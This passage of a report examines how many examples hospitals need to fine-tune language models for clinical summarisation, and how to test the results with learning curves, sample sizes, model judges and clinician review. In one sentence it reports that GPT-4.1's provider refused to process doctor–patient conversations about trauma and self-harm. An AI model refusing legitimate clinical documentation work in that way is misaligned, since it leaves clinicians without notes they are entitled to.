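Most other clinical learning curves come from classification, where the model picks a label, or extraction, where it copies out facts. Losch and colleagues also classified patients' smoking status from discharge summaries, and *SynthEHR-eviction* describes a classifier for evictions mentioned in health records. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* reports one curve for a writing task, in which a model rewrote doctors' directions for taking a medicine in the form pharmacists use.

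| Source | Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losch and colleagues | Classification | Accuracy of 41% with 53 examples, 62% with 101, 86% with 201 and 91% with 398 |
| *SynthEHR-eviction* | Classification | Score of 0.75 with 200 examples, 0.85 with 3,000, 0.91 with 5,000 and 0.85 with 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Extraction | As accurate as a second human annotator with 43 to 100 reports |
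| *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering* | Question answering | Seven of eight curves rose fairly steadily from 50 to 250 papers |
| *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* | Text generation | Worse than a set of rules with 100 examples, and better than Claude with ten examples in its prompt after 10,000 |

Losch and colleagues' score of 62% with 101 examples is less impressive than the steep curve suggests, because answering "unknown" for every patient would have scored 61%, one fewer correct out of 104. Their models made only one pass through the data, so more training might have raised the score.

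A comparison outside medicine also supports using simple baselines. *Train After You Measure* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a low-rank adapter sorted one person's emails by type. A method based on word counts was more accurate at every training-set size, scoring 73.8% against the adapter's 66.5% at 100 labels. The adapter's accuracy rose to 75.8% at 300 labels but fell to 73.3% at 500, so a team that stopped at 300 would have wrongly expected further gains at 500. For a summariser, the equivalent baseline is the untuned model with a good prompt.

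Liu and colleagues report the most encouraging result for a set of a hundred. They trained on a quarter, half and all of each dataset's training reports. For breast, prostate and bone marrow reports, the model matched the second annotator with about a quarter of the training set, the smallest share they tried, so it may have needed fewer. For kidney reports it needed all 95. But these numbers leave out the reports used to choose settings, of which there were 71 for kidney and 293 for breast. The second annotator was a medical student, who agreed with the first on every item in only 75.5% of breast reports.

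Extraction is also easier to learn than summarisation, because the clinicians have already decided which facts matter and written them into the question. A summariser has to select those facts for each patient.

### Why curves differ between tasks

*Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train classifiers for ten different diagnoses in discharge notes, with 100 to 10,000 training notes. The researchers drew ten random training sets at each size and tested on 5,000 held-out notes. The learning curves differed considerably between diagnoses. With 600 notes, all ten classifiers reached 95% of the accuracy they had with 10,000, but with 100 to 300 notes they often fell short.

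The 95% mark is lower than it sounds. If half the notes have the diagnosis, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A classifier that ends at 85% passes the mark at about 81%, when it still has an eighth of its improvement over guessing to make. The labels were also billing codes rather than a clinician's reading of each note, so the 600 are not quite the "gold standard annotations" the paper calls them.

Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the differences to the words in the notes. Some words strongly predict a diagnosis, as "metformin" does for diabetes, and others are noise. At 10,000 notes, accuracy was about 0.04 higher for every 100 additional strong predictors and about 0.02 lower for every 100 additional noisy words. Tasks with more strong predictors and fewer noisy words also had steeper curves. These figures are rough because they rest on nine diagnoses, after the researchers excluded hypertension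 as an outlier.

For diabetes, a classifier trained on 1,000 notes relied on the same main terms as one trained on 12,000. The extra notes mostly helped the classifier ignore words like "with" and "hospital".

Summarisation also has strong and noisy signals. House headings are a strong signal, so the curve for format should flatten early. The curve for content should rise more slowly because the sentences that determine it are scattered through a noisy chart. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that isolating the relevant parts of a document may help more than adding documents. A hospital could do this by giving the model only the relevant sections of the record, as the emergency physicians in Seoul did.

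### How many test cases

A curve is only as good as the test behind each point. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two separate groups gives the number of cases needed for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' counts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

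Hegselmann and colleagues found that unsupported statements fell from an average of 2.60 to 1.55 with cleaned examples (standard deviations 2.39 and 1.99). To detect a fall of this size, the formula gives about 69 cases per model. In a paired analysis of the same patients, the term in brackets becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' counts. With a correlation of 0.5, about 35 patients are enough.

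With 20 cases, an unpaired test would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 1.05. Halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed. Detecting a fall of about half a statement takes roughly 140 patients, even with pairing.

Van Veen and colleagues tested on 250 cases for most of their datasets and 100 for consultations. A hospital with a hundred examples can't set aside that many, but it can keep most of them for training and test on recent patients outside the set. It doesn't need polished reference summaries for those patients, because counting unsupported statements requires only the source and the new summary, and counting omissions requires a list of key facts.

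The evaluation mainly requires clinicians' time. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators took about 12 minutes to label each model-written summary. With 36 patients and three versions of the model (untuned, 35 examples and 70 examples), one clinician would need about 22 hours to label all the summaries. Training each tuned version three times and taking a third of the patients' summaries from each run would make the result also reflect the variation between runs, without adding to the clinician's work.

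Small test sets also weaken claims that a model is as good as a person. Liu and colleagues calculated that their test on 294 breast reports could rule out a shortfall of more than 6.3 percentage points, while their test on 72 kidney reports could rule out only one of more than 13.5. "Non-inferior" on the kidney reports therefore means only that the model is unlikely to be more than 13.5 points worse than the second annotator.

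Serious errors need the largest tests because they are rare. If 3% of summaries contain a serious error, a sample of 100 will still include none about 5% of the time. A hospital that finds no serious errors in 100 summaries can therefore rule out a rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. If it writes 10,000 summaries a year, a 3% rate means 300 summaries with serious errors. Finding none in 30 summaries is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 summaries without a serious error to lower the upper limit to 1%.

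### What each measure can detect

A program can count most format errors, such as missing headings or excessive length. Finding the other errors requires judging the content, and there are four common ways to do that.

| Measure | What it compares the summary with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | The wording of the reference summary | Hardly changes when a dose is wrong |
| Entity-based measures, such as MEDCON and RadGraph-F1 | The medical terms in the reference summary | Penalise a true fact that the reference leaves out |
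| Model judge | The source, using written criteria | Can miss errors and favour text written by models |
| Clinician review | The source, using clinical knowledge | Slow, and reviewers disagree |

ROUGE ranked the models in the hundred-summary experiment in almost the reverse order of the human ratings, and it matched human judgement only slightly better in a newer study. In *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Ahmed and Yousuf Sadeque (2026) tuned four open models on 1,201 dialogues. ROUGE and the physician who read the notes agreed on the best and worst models but disagreed on the order of the middle two. Meditron-7B scored 0.456 on ROUGE-1 and Mistral-7B only 0.389, but the physician rated Mistral slightly higher overall, 4.71 against 4.63 out of 5. With one rater and such close ratings, the study mainly shows that a large gap in ROUGE can correspond to no visible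 gap in quality.

Entity-based measures improve on ROUGE by ignoring differences in phrasing, but they still rely on the same faulty references. The two kinds of measure can also give conflicting results. In Lyu and colleagues' study, clinical pretraining raised the 3-billion-weight model's ROUGE-L but slightly lowered its RadGraph-F1. No radiologist rated the impressions, so there is no way to tell which measure was right.

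How well model judges agreed with clinicians depended heavily on the model in a study by Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. The judges scored summaries of patients' records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an agreement of 0.818 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.332, and 0.560 after further training. Scoring a summary with o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, while a clinician took about 10 minutes. The test set had 40 summaries, and the researchers compared the median of seven clinicians with the median of seven runs of the judge, which smooths out mistakes that a single run would make.

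*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results with six open models on German hospital texts. Even a judge chosen because it matched the experts well gave a different rating in 57.2% of decisions. When it chose the better of two discharge summaries, it changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons. Another judge, used to find errors in letters to patients, kept its miss rate to 10% of the errors clinicians had marked as major or critical only by raising many false alarms. The weakest configuration missed 87%.

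Both studies can be right. In Pakull and colleagues' data, agreement statistics for ratings of single texts ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, which looks respectable, yet more than half of the individual ratings differed. A statistic pooled over many criteria can stay high even when most ratings are off by one point in the same direction. The studies also used different languages and models, and the audit included no closed models, which may be better judges.

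The direction of the errors is the bigger problem for a hospital. The judge rated the accuracy of hospital report summaries higher than the experts did in a net 64% of cases (those it rated higher minus those it rated lower), but it underrated thoroughness. Every judge also favoured text written by models, and the judges reversed 17% to 34% of their choices when the order of the two summaries was swapped. A hospital using such a judge to compare a tuned model's summaries with doctors' summaries would therefore get a result biased towards the model.

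More detailed instructions don't reliably fix this. Written rules for each criterion made the judges' ratings worse, while examples of expert judgements improved most of them. But *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, notes that examples made GPT-4o a worse judge in Croxford and colleagues' study.

Model judges also seem weaker on omissions than on errors of fact. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which concerns answers to patients' questions about their eyes, a model's assessments agreed with a senior ophthalmologist's better on accuracy (0.79) than on completeness (0.44). A junior doctor's agreement with the same ophthalmologist was 0.66 on accuracy and 0.57 on completeness. A model judge could therefore replace a second reader for accuracy in that task, but not for completeness.

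Another approach is to test whether somebody could use the summary. In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict heart failure from admission notes or from summaries of them. Predictions from the full notes scored 0.94 on average and those from the shortest summaries 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model judge had rated the shortest summaries the most factually reliable, so checking only for unsupported statements would have favoured the version that had lost the most information. Training a predictor takes thousands of records, but a hospital can apply the same idea by asking a clinician to answer five set questions about each patient from the summary alone, then checking the answers against the chart.

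For a set of a hundred examples, ROUGE is useful mainly for spotting failed training runs. A model judge can first flag suspicious passages in the summaries, provided a clinician also reads a sample of the summaries in which it flags nothing. The decision to put the model into use should be based on counts made by clinicians who read the summaries beside their sources.

### An acceptance checklist

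The hospital should write down its pass marks before anyone reads the test summaries, and put the tuned model into use only if it meets all of them.

- No test patient appears in the training or validation cases, or among the examples in the prompt.
- The tuned model makes fewer errors than the untuned model with its best prompt, and the gap is larger than the spread between at least three training runs.
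- Two clinicians have counted unsupported statements and omissions separately, with the source open and without knowing which model wrote each summary.
- Both counts are below the pass mark at the upper end of their 95% intervals, not just on average.
- At least 100 summaries contain no serious error, and the hospital accepts that the true rate could still be 3%. If it can't accept that, it has tested more.
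- The model flags a missing dose and a contradictory drug list in records altered to include them.
- No important group of patients does much worse than the average.
- If omissions or unsupported statements were still falling at the largest training size, somebody has compared the cost of more examples with the likely gain.
- The hospital has kept the test cases, the prompt and the scoring rules, so that it can run the same test again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

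## Long records, rare conditions and other hospitals

Meeting the pass marks shows only that a model works on patients like those in the test set. The hundred-summary experiment used hospital courses of at most 4,000 characters, written in English at one American hospital. A model tuned that way could still fail on a three-week stay, a disease missing from its examples, or notes from a nearby hospital. More examples would fix some of these failures. Others come from the source text, the base model or the reference summaries, and in those cases more examples of the same kind could make things worse.

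### Longer sources

In the Boston notes, the hospital course makes up only about a quarter of the text before the discharge instructions. It is already a doctor's summary of what mattered, so a model that rewrites it for the patient mostly restates the doctor's choices. When a model works from the full note, it also has to select what to include.

Aali and colleagues tested the effect of length in 2024. They sorted discharge notes into three groups and tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 13B on 2,000 notes from each.

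| Length of source | Average source, tokens | Average hospital course, tokens | Source tokens per summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 711 | 104 | 6.8 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 tokens | 1,471 | 148 | 9.9 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 tokens | 2,496 | 225 | 11.1 |

As the notes got longer, the tuned models' summaries became less similar to the clinicians', while those from GPT-4 with one example in its prompt stayed about as similar. One reason may be that the model had to leave out a larger share of each longer note (last column). Copies tuned on short notes also did worse on longer ones. A copy tuned on all three groups did best on notes over 1,024 tokens, although it may have had three times as many examples.

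Five clinicians, three of them radiologists, then rated summaries of 30 notes. All the scores for GPT-4's summaries were at least 3 out of 5, compared with 47% of the scores for the tuned Llama 2's summaries and 40% for the clinicians' own. All 30 notes came from the shortest group, so these ratings don't show how well the models summarise long notes.

Even the longest records were easier to summarise than a real chart because they included the discharge diagnosis and instructions, in which someone had already summarised part of the stay.

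If 2,000 short notes didn't prepare a model for long ones, a hundred are unlikely to. But short records are more convenient. Hegselmann and colleagues chose them to reduce their annotators' work. Rodrigues and Lopes dropped every admission with more than 7,600 tokens of notes because of the limits of their models and hardware, leaving 21,339 of 47,006 admissions. A hospital that picks short records because they are quicker to check will tune its model on its simpler patients. It needs examples with the same spread of lengths as the records on its wards, and adding more short ones won't provide that.

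A tester can spot this failure by comparing the share of key facts missing from summaries of the longest quarter of test records with the share missing from summaries of the shortest quarter. Simply counting omissions would be misleading, because long records contain more key facts to omit.

### Whole admissions

Lin and colleagues used the notes from whole admissions to build OmitEHR, a program that looks for omissions in a finished hospital course summary. The program learned from 3,500 admissions which source sentences clinicians tend to cover in their summaries. For a new admission, it ranks the source sentences, takes the top 100, and has a language model check which of them the summary leaves out.

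The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions, and two clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and an average of 2.84 per summary. The true number could be higher, because nobody searched the full records for other omissions. It could also be lower, because the candidates included no decoys to test how readily the clinicians said yes. The clinicians often disagreed. At least one of them counted 141 of the 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. Current models are stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro and may omit less.

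Simple rules about where to look barely predict what clinicians include in a summary. Ranking sentences by position, length or repetition scored 0.54, 0.59 and 0.51, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method based on the words in each sentence scored 0.77. GPT-5-mini scored 0.81 without any local examples, and the best model trained on the 3,500 admissions scored 0.83. By this measure, training on a hospital's own summaries would add little to what a general model can already do.

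The clinicians' review gave a different result. Both clinicians confirmed only 17 of the 250 candidates that GPT-5-mini had ranked, against 71 for the trained model. Their review deserves more weight because GPT-5-mini produced the labels for the first comparison, and those labels agreed only moderately with clinicians'. Local summaries therefore probably contain information about what to include that a general model lacks. It is uncertain whether a hundred summaries contain enough of it, since the trained model learned from 35 times as many admissions.

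### Facts that are missing from the notes

Some of what doctors write at discharge isn't in the earlier notes. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) studied 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive care patients at the Boston hospital. They had a language model split each physician's discharge summary into single facts and look for each one in the earlier notes, and it found support for only 18.8% of them. The others may well be true, since doctors draw on more than the notes.

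The researchers then had two models of the same size summarise the same notes: the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medically specialised Med42.

| Facts in the physicians' summaries | Number | Included by Llama-3.3-70B | Included by Med42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support found in the notes | 6,301 | 2,091 (33%) | 2,700 (43%) |
| No support found | 27,221 | 516 (2%) | 650 (2%) |

The problem in the first row is which facts the model includes. Llama's summaries contained 6,814 supported facts, slightly more than the physicians' summaries, but the physicians had left out over half of the facts Llama included. Good examples might bring the model's selection closer to the physicians'.

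Examples can't solve the problem in the second row. A hundred summaries like these would contain about 13,600 facts unsupported by the text the model was given, and tuning on them would train it to guess. A hospital that measured progress with ROUGE might not notice the guessing. Across Llama's summaries, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts and at only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones.

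The 18.8% figure is probably too low. The checking model accepted a fact only if a single stretch of the notes supported every detail, so a fact that combined details from two notes could fail. The checking model also seems to have missed some support. It found none for 3,603 facts in Llama's summaries, yet 946 of those matched what the physicians had written. Some would have been safe guesses, but Llama's only information about the patients came from the notes, so guesses are unlikely to account for that many matches.

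*Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025), which uses the same database, also reports that missing notes led to worse summaries. The clinician who read Rodrigues and Lopes's summaries found that no model reliably included everything in the doctors' versions, and the researchers attributed this largely to gaps in the notes. The sections they found hardest included discharge medications and follow-up, which doctors often decide only on the last day. These gaps may help explain why tuning on 20,357 admissions barely improved the researchers' models.

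Inconsistent reference summaries can also limit a model's performance when the source is fuller. *Fine-Tuning LLaMA2 for Summarizing Discharge Notes* (2025) describes a Llama 2 13B tuned on 1,000 notes from two cardiac units to write the hospital course from the rest of the discharge note. In 40 test cases, its summaries contained on average 47.6% of the important information in the hospital courses written by doctors. The researchers found that some of the doctors' versions were short and shallow, others were too long, and they had no common structure. A model can't learn how much to include from such inconsistent examples, and another thousand from the same doctors would be just as inconsistent.

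A second version, trained on notes with medical terms marked in brackets, reached 54.8%. Its summaries were also about a tenth longer, which may explain some of the gain.

To find the cause of an omission, a tester can look for the missing fact in the source notes. If it isn't there, the hospital needs to give the model another type of note or leave that section to the doctor. If the fact is there and a stronger untuned model includes it, the cause is probably the base model or the tuning. If the reference summaries tend to omit the same kind of fact, the hospital should correct them before collecting more.

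### Rare conditions and unusual drugs

A hundred random examples will include few cases of any rare condition, and often none. This matters more for a hospital's own customs than for medical knowledge. A large model's pretraining data covers Addison's disease, so the model has probably learned that these patients mustn't suddenly stop their steroids. But if a particular hospital wants every summary for these patients to mention an emergency injection kit, an example or the prompt has to include that rule.

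Small models have less of this background knowledge, and a few examples can't supply it. A model can learn from one case of Addison's disease what to write for that patient, but not what else could go wrong in the next patient with the disease.

Common patterns can also distort the summary of an unusual patient. In the experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, planted diagnoses carried over more often when they fitted the patient's main illness. Tuning on a hundred mostly ordinary patients could plausibly strengthen this tendency, though their experiment didn't test that. The hundred-summary experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues can't show whether it does either, because they didn't sort errors by disease, and their 20 test patients would have included too few cases of any one disease to compare.

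Adding random examples is a slow remedy, and a few chosen cases would do more, at least for teaching local custom.

A tester can check how a model handles unusual drugs without waiting for patients who take them. The tester takes an ordinary record, replaces a common drug throughout with a rarer one used for the same purpose, adjusts the dose, and compares the model's summaries of the two versions. The model fails if it leaves out the rarer drug, names the common one, or gives advice that applies only to the common one.

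Rare conditions need real or carefully constructed cases, and results need to be reported by group. Park and colleagues used a fixed table of diagnosis code ranges to assign diagnoses to 20 specialties. They labelled each of a patient's findings as key, supporting, background or a distractor. A whole-patient summary had to include the key findings, which averaged 18.8 per patient. A hospital could group its own test cases by diagnosis code too, but its clinicians would have to decide which findings are key. If the model misses far more key findings in one specialty than in the others, the next examples should come from that specialty.

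### Notes that disagree

In a long record, many disagreements between notes are updates. For example, a doctor diagnoses pneumonia on Monday, and a scan rules it out on Wednesday. The model has to follow the order of the notes and report the later view. But if the record gives two different doses of the same drug on the same day, the model should flag them.

Examples that use the hospital course as the source probably teach little about either situation, because the doctor who wrote it has usually settled such disagreements already. A model tuned on a hundred of these examples could do well in tests and then struggle when the hospital gives it the daily notes. Adding more examples of the same kind would not help with this.

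Reference summaries can teach a model to ignore conflicts with the record. In one case from *Fine-Tuning LLaMA2 for Summarizing Discharge Notes*, the discharge note listed atorvastatin at 40 mg and mentioned no change, but the doctor's hospital course gave 80 mg. The note also mentioned a son accompanying the patient, while the hospital course mentioned a daughter. The 80 mg may be correct if the doctor knew about a late change, but a model trained on this pair learns to write a dose that differs from the record without flagging the difference.

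Some checks for unsupported statements will miss outdated facts. Dua and colleagues' checking model counted a fact as supported if any part of the notes supported it, so a summary that included a pneumonia diagnosis discarded on Wednesday would pass because Monday's note supported it. A tester should therefore list a few facts that changed during each long stay, such as a diagnosis or a dose, and check which version is in the summary.

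### Another hospital or specialty

An adapter learns one hospital's headings and what its phrases usually imply. In the Erlangen letters, the words "planned treatment" in the header led the model to write that the patient had agreed to it. In a department that uses "planned" more loosely, the same inference would produce more false statements about consent.

The closest test of moving a model between sites comes from a different task, writing reports from EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) compares a version of its model trained and tested at one site with a version trained at a second site and tested at the first.

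| Where the model trained | ROUGE-1 at the first site | BERTScore at the first site |
|---|---|---|
| First site | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| Second site | 0.359 | 0.802 |

BERTScore compares texts by the meaning of their words in context, so differences in phrasing have less effect on the score. It fell much less than ROUGE-1, and the researchers conclude from this that the transferred model kept much of the content and lost mainly the first site's reporting style. The first site also had a wider range of visits and more reports with several sections, which the transferred model had never seen.

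The loss of style is clear, but the content may have suffered more than the small fall in BERTScore suggests, because even poor summaries get fairly high scores. In Rodrigues and Lopes's tests, the tuned Llama 2 scored 0.779, although the clinician gave its summaries the lowest possible rating for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Scores from different studies aren't strictly comparable, but 0.802 is still weak evidence that a report has the right content.

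If a tuned model fails at a new hospital mainly because of style, a few examples from that hospital may be enough to fix it, while more examples from the old hospital would only reinforce the old style. Lyu and colleagues' results on chest X-rays are encouraging. A small model already trained on reports from Boston needed only five examples from Indiana to get most of the way to its final score.

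Wrong headings and lengths will show up in the first few summaries at a new site. Content errors take longer to find because someone has to check the summaries against the charts. A new note template at the same hospital can cause similar problems. If allergies move to a different part of the record, a model tuned on records that list them at the top may start leaving them out. A sudden rise in one kind of omission after a template change would suggest this has happened.

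A change of specialty is harder, because clinicians in the new specialty also want different facts. The researchers who tuned Llama 2 on cardiac notes warn that their results may not carry over to other specialties. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) is a pilot study in neonatal intensive care, where doctors, nurses and therapists write hundreds of notes about one baby. The researchers tuned models with 8 and 70 billion weights to sort the sentences in such notes by category, and concluded that a large enough model was critical for transfer between clinical fields. This suggests that part of the problem is the base model rather than the number of examples, although sorting sentences is easier than summarising them.

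### Another language

*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes the widest comparison across languages, a competition called MultiClinSum-2. It covered 15 languages, with about 27,000 pairs of case reports and summaries in each. The texts came from published medical literature, which is tidier than hospital notes, and the sets were hundreds of times larger than a hospital's hundred examples. The results are therefore more useful for showing how to test in another language than how many examples tuning takes.

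The most successful team, ixa-sum, entered its second system in at least five languages. A model judge scored completeness from 0 to 1.

| Language | ROUGE-1 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Catalan | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| English | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The two measures rank the languages in almost opposite orders. ROUGE depends on exact words, and languages differ in how often they change word endings or join words together, so a hospital shouldn't apply a ROUGE pass mark set for English to another language. The judge may not be reliable either. It was a small model, with 9 billion parameters, and it scored nearly every leading system at about 0.70 for fluency in every language, which suggests that its scores barely separate good systems from better ones.

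A low score in one language may reflect the team's system rather than the language. The team DACHausa scored 0.69 for completeness in Catalan but only 0.46 in German, where another team, ixa-sum, scored 0.83. DACHausa was the only team to enter in Czech, Danish and Greek, so there is no other team to compare it with in those languages.

The judge also scored whether the summaries of a case matched across languages, and this was the weakest of its four clinical measures. DACHausa scored between 0.27 and 0.36 in the seven languages for which the organisers list results. A hospital that writes to patients in two languages should have a bilingual clinician compare both versions of the same summary, because both can read well but include different facts.

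How much a hundred examples help in another language probably depends on how well the base model already knows that language. If the model writes it well, the examples only need to teach the hospital's style and choice of content, but a hundred discharge instructions are far too few to teach a model medical Czech or Greek. A hospital can check this before collecting any examples by having a clinician who speaks the language read a dozen summaries from the untuned model. If the summaries contain mistranslated terms or broken grammar, the hospital should choose another base model.

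## What to add when a hundred examples fall short

Once a hospital knows which errors its tuned model makes, it can choose a remedy that suits them. The obvious one is to add more example summaries, which is worthwhile if errors were still falling at the largest training size. Other remedies use things the hospital may have more of, such as better and worse drafts of the same summary, corrections clinicians already make, unlabelled notes, or computing time.

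### More pairs, and a check on every note

In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained a low-rank adapter for the small, 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on 9,250 examples, nearly a hundred times what many hospitals have. Each example paired a synthetic conversation between doctor and patient with a visit note in four sections. The researchers compared the adapted model with GPT-4.1 on 250 further conversations.

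Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every draft against the conversation. To pass, a note had to have at least 90% of its claims supported by the conversation (with some allowance for standard phrasing), cover at least 90% of the key facts, put its facts in the right sections, and make no critical unsupported claim. If a note failed, the model that wrote it revised only the faulty sections, up to a limit of three drafts.

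| | Tuned Gemma 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that passed on the first draft | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| Notes that passed within three drafts | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| Key facts covered by the last draft | 95.2% | 98.5% |
| Critical unsupported claims in the last drafts | 13 | 1 |

GPT-4.1 was then used on the 62 conversations on which Gemma had failed. The combined system produced passing notes for 249 of the 250 conversations, against 246 for GPT-4.1 alone. Two of the three extra notes came from conversations about trauma and self-harm that GPT-4.1's provider had refused to process.

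The study is more informative about checking than about the value of 9,250 training pairs. It doesn't compare the tuned model with an untuned Gemma or one tuned on fewer pairs, so it can't show what the extra pairs added. Even with all 9,250, nearly three-quarters of the first drafts failed.

The pass mark is also debatable. Only 32.4% of the reference notes would have passed, mainly because they left out facts the checker required. Among the 183 Gemma notes that needed rewriting, coverage of key facts improved in 176, but overlap with the reference note fell in 165. If a hospital had used its hundred examples to teach brevity, the rewriting could undo that unless the hospital changed the checker's criteria to match. Claude decided which notes passed, and no clinician judged them.

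GPT-4.1 marked missing information an average of 3.44 times per note, with entries such as "Past Medical History: Not documented". The tuned Gemma never did, presumably because its training notes had no such entries. Adding more notes without them wouldn't teach it to mark missing information.

The system raised the total cost of the 250 notes from $29.28 to $51.04. Spending on GPT-4.1 fell from $2.50 to $0.73, but Gemma needed more drafts and Claude had to check each one. The conversations still went to an outside company for checking, so a hospital that uses a small model for privacy would also need a local checker. Fatehi and colleagues leave open how weak a checker can be before it stops catching errors.

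### Learning from a better and a worse summary

Instruction tuning shows a model only what to write. *Preference tuning* uses two summaries of the same source, one of them marked as better. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises this loss:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the source, y⁺ the better summary and y⁻ the worse one. The probability of a summary is p under the model being trained and p₀ under a frozen copy from before training. Each ratio measures how much more probable training has made that summary. The loss falls as the ratio for the better summary rises relative to the ratio for the worse one. The function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so once the gap is wide, widening it further barely lowers the loss. A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy.

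This works well for reducing unsupported statements. Suppose two discharge letters are identical until the last line, where one contains an invented appointment. The terms for the shared text cancel, so the model is trained only on the difference in the last line. In instruction tuning, that line would be a few tokens among more than a hundred.

A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the better and worse summaries, so it can fall while both become less probable, provided the worse one drops faster. Teams usually apply DPO after instruction tuning, when the model already writes acceptable summaries, but someone still has to read the summaries it writes after DPO.

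Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared the two methods on four kinds of clinical task. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Training examples | Untuned | Instruction tuning | DPO added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
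| Answering medical exam questions | 4,095 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Triage: who should answer a message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Triage: whether a message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Mistral 7B's summarisation score rose from 3.93 to 3.98 with instruction tuning and to 4.08 with DPO. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning is enough for simple rules and that DPO helps with harder judgements. But an earlier version of the work, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a task that depended on interpreting laboratory values, and neither method clearly improved performance on it.

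The gains in summarisation are statistically significant but small, and the study design favours them. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, the much weaker Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results, so a model could score higher simply by sounding more like GPT-4. Nobody counted unsupported statements or omissions, and the discharge notes were synthetic. DPO took about three times as long to train.

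Most hospitals couldn't have clinicians write anywhere near 4,500 pairs, but pairs can take little extra work. A hospital that has cleaned a hundred summaries already has a hundred pairs, with the doctor's original as the worse version in each. These studies didn't test whether a hundred pairs are enough.

Software can also produce preference pairs. Seethakantha and colleagues used an error detector to guide a model in revising its own drafts, then treated each revision as better than the original. This needs no human labels, but the pairs are only as good as the detector. It may also teach the model to write less, because a summary with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) guards against this by keeping a pair only if both summaries make about the same number of claims.

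### Corrections that clinicians make anyway

Clinicians who use AI scribes correct a draft before signing it, so each visit produces a draft and a corrected note. A hospital can use the corrected note as a target for instruction tuning, or as the preferred output in a preference pair. It can also train a second model to turn drafts into corrected notes.

Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, tried the last of these at Included Health, an American telehealth company. GPT-4o drafted the notes. The company didn't keep visit transcripts, so the researchers trained a small model, BART, on about 130,000 pairs of drafts and corrected notes. They worked only on the section on the patient's current illness.

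| Version of the section | Average characters | Similarity to the clinicians' version (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's draft | 1,215 | 0.97 |
| Clinicians' corrected version | 1,169 | – |
| BART's revision of the draft | 1,005 | 0.92 |

BART shortened the drafts by 17%, whereas the clinicians had shortened them by only 4%. The researchers present BART's cut as a gain in conciseness, but its versions were less similar to the clinicians' than the untouched drafts were, so by that measure its edits made the drafts worse.

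Morse and colleagues found BART's versions of the notes less repetitive, but some had lost "pertinent negatives", such as a statement that a patient with a cough has no chest pain, which a doctor may need to rule out something serious. The researchers hadn't yet asked clinicians which version they preferred, so the results show only that a model can learn to shorten notes.

Without the transcript, BART also could not restore a fact that the draft had missed. If a clinician had added such a fact from memory, the training pair would have taught BART to add facts that its input didn't support. Jeong and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering out unsupported edits. A hospital that wants to train a model on corrections should therefore keep the source with each draft, if its privacy rules allow.

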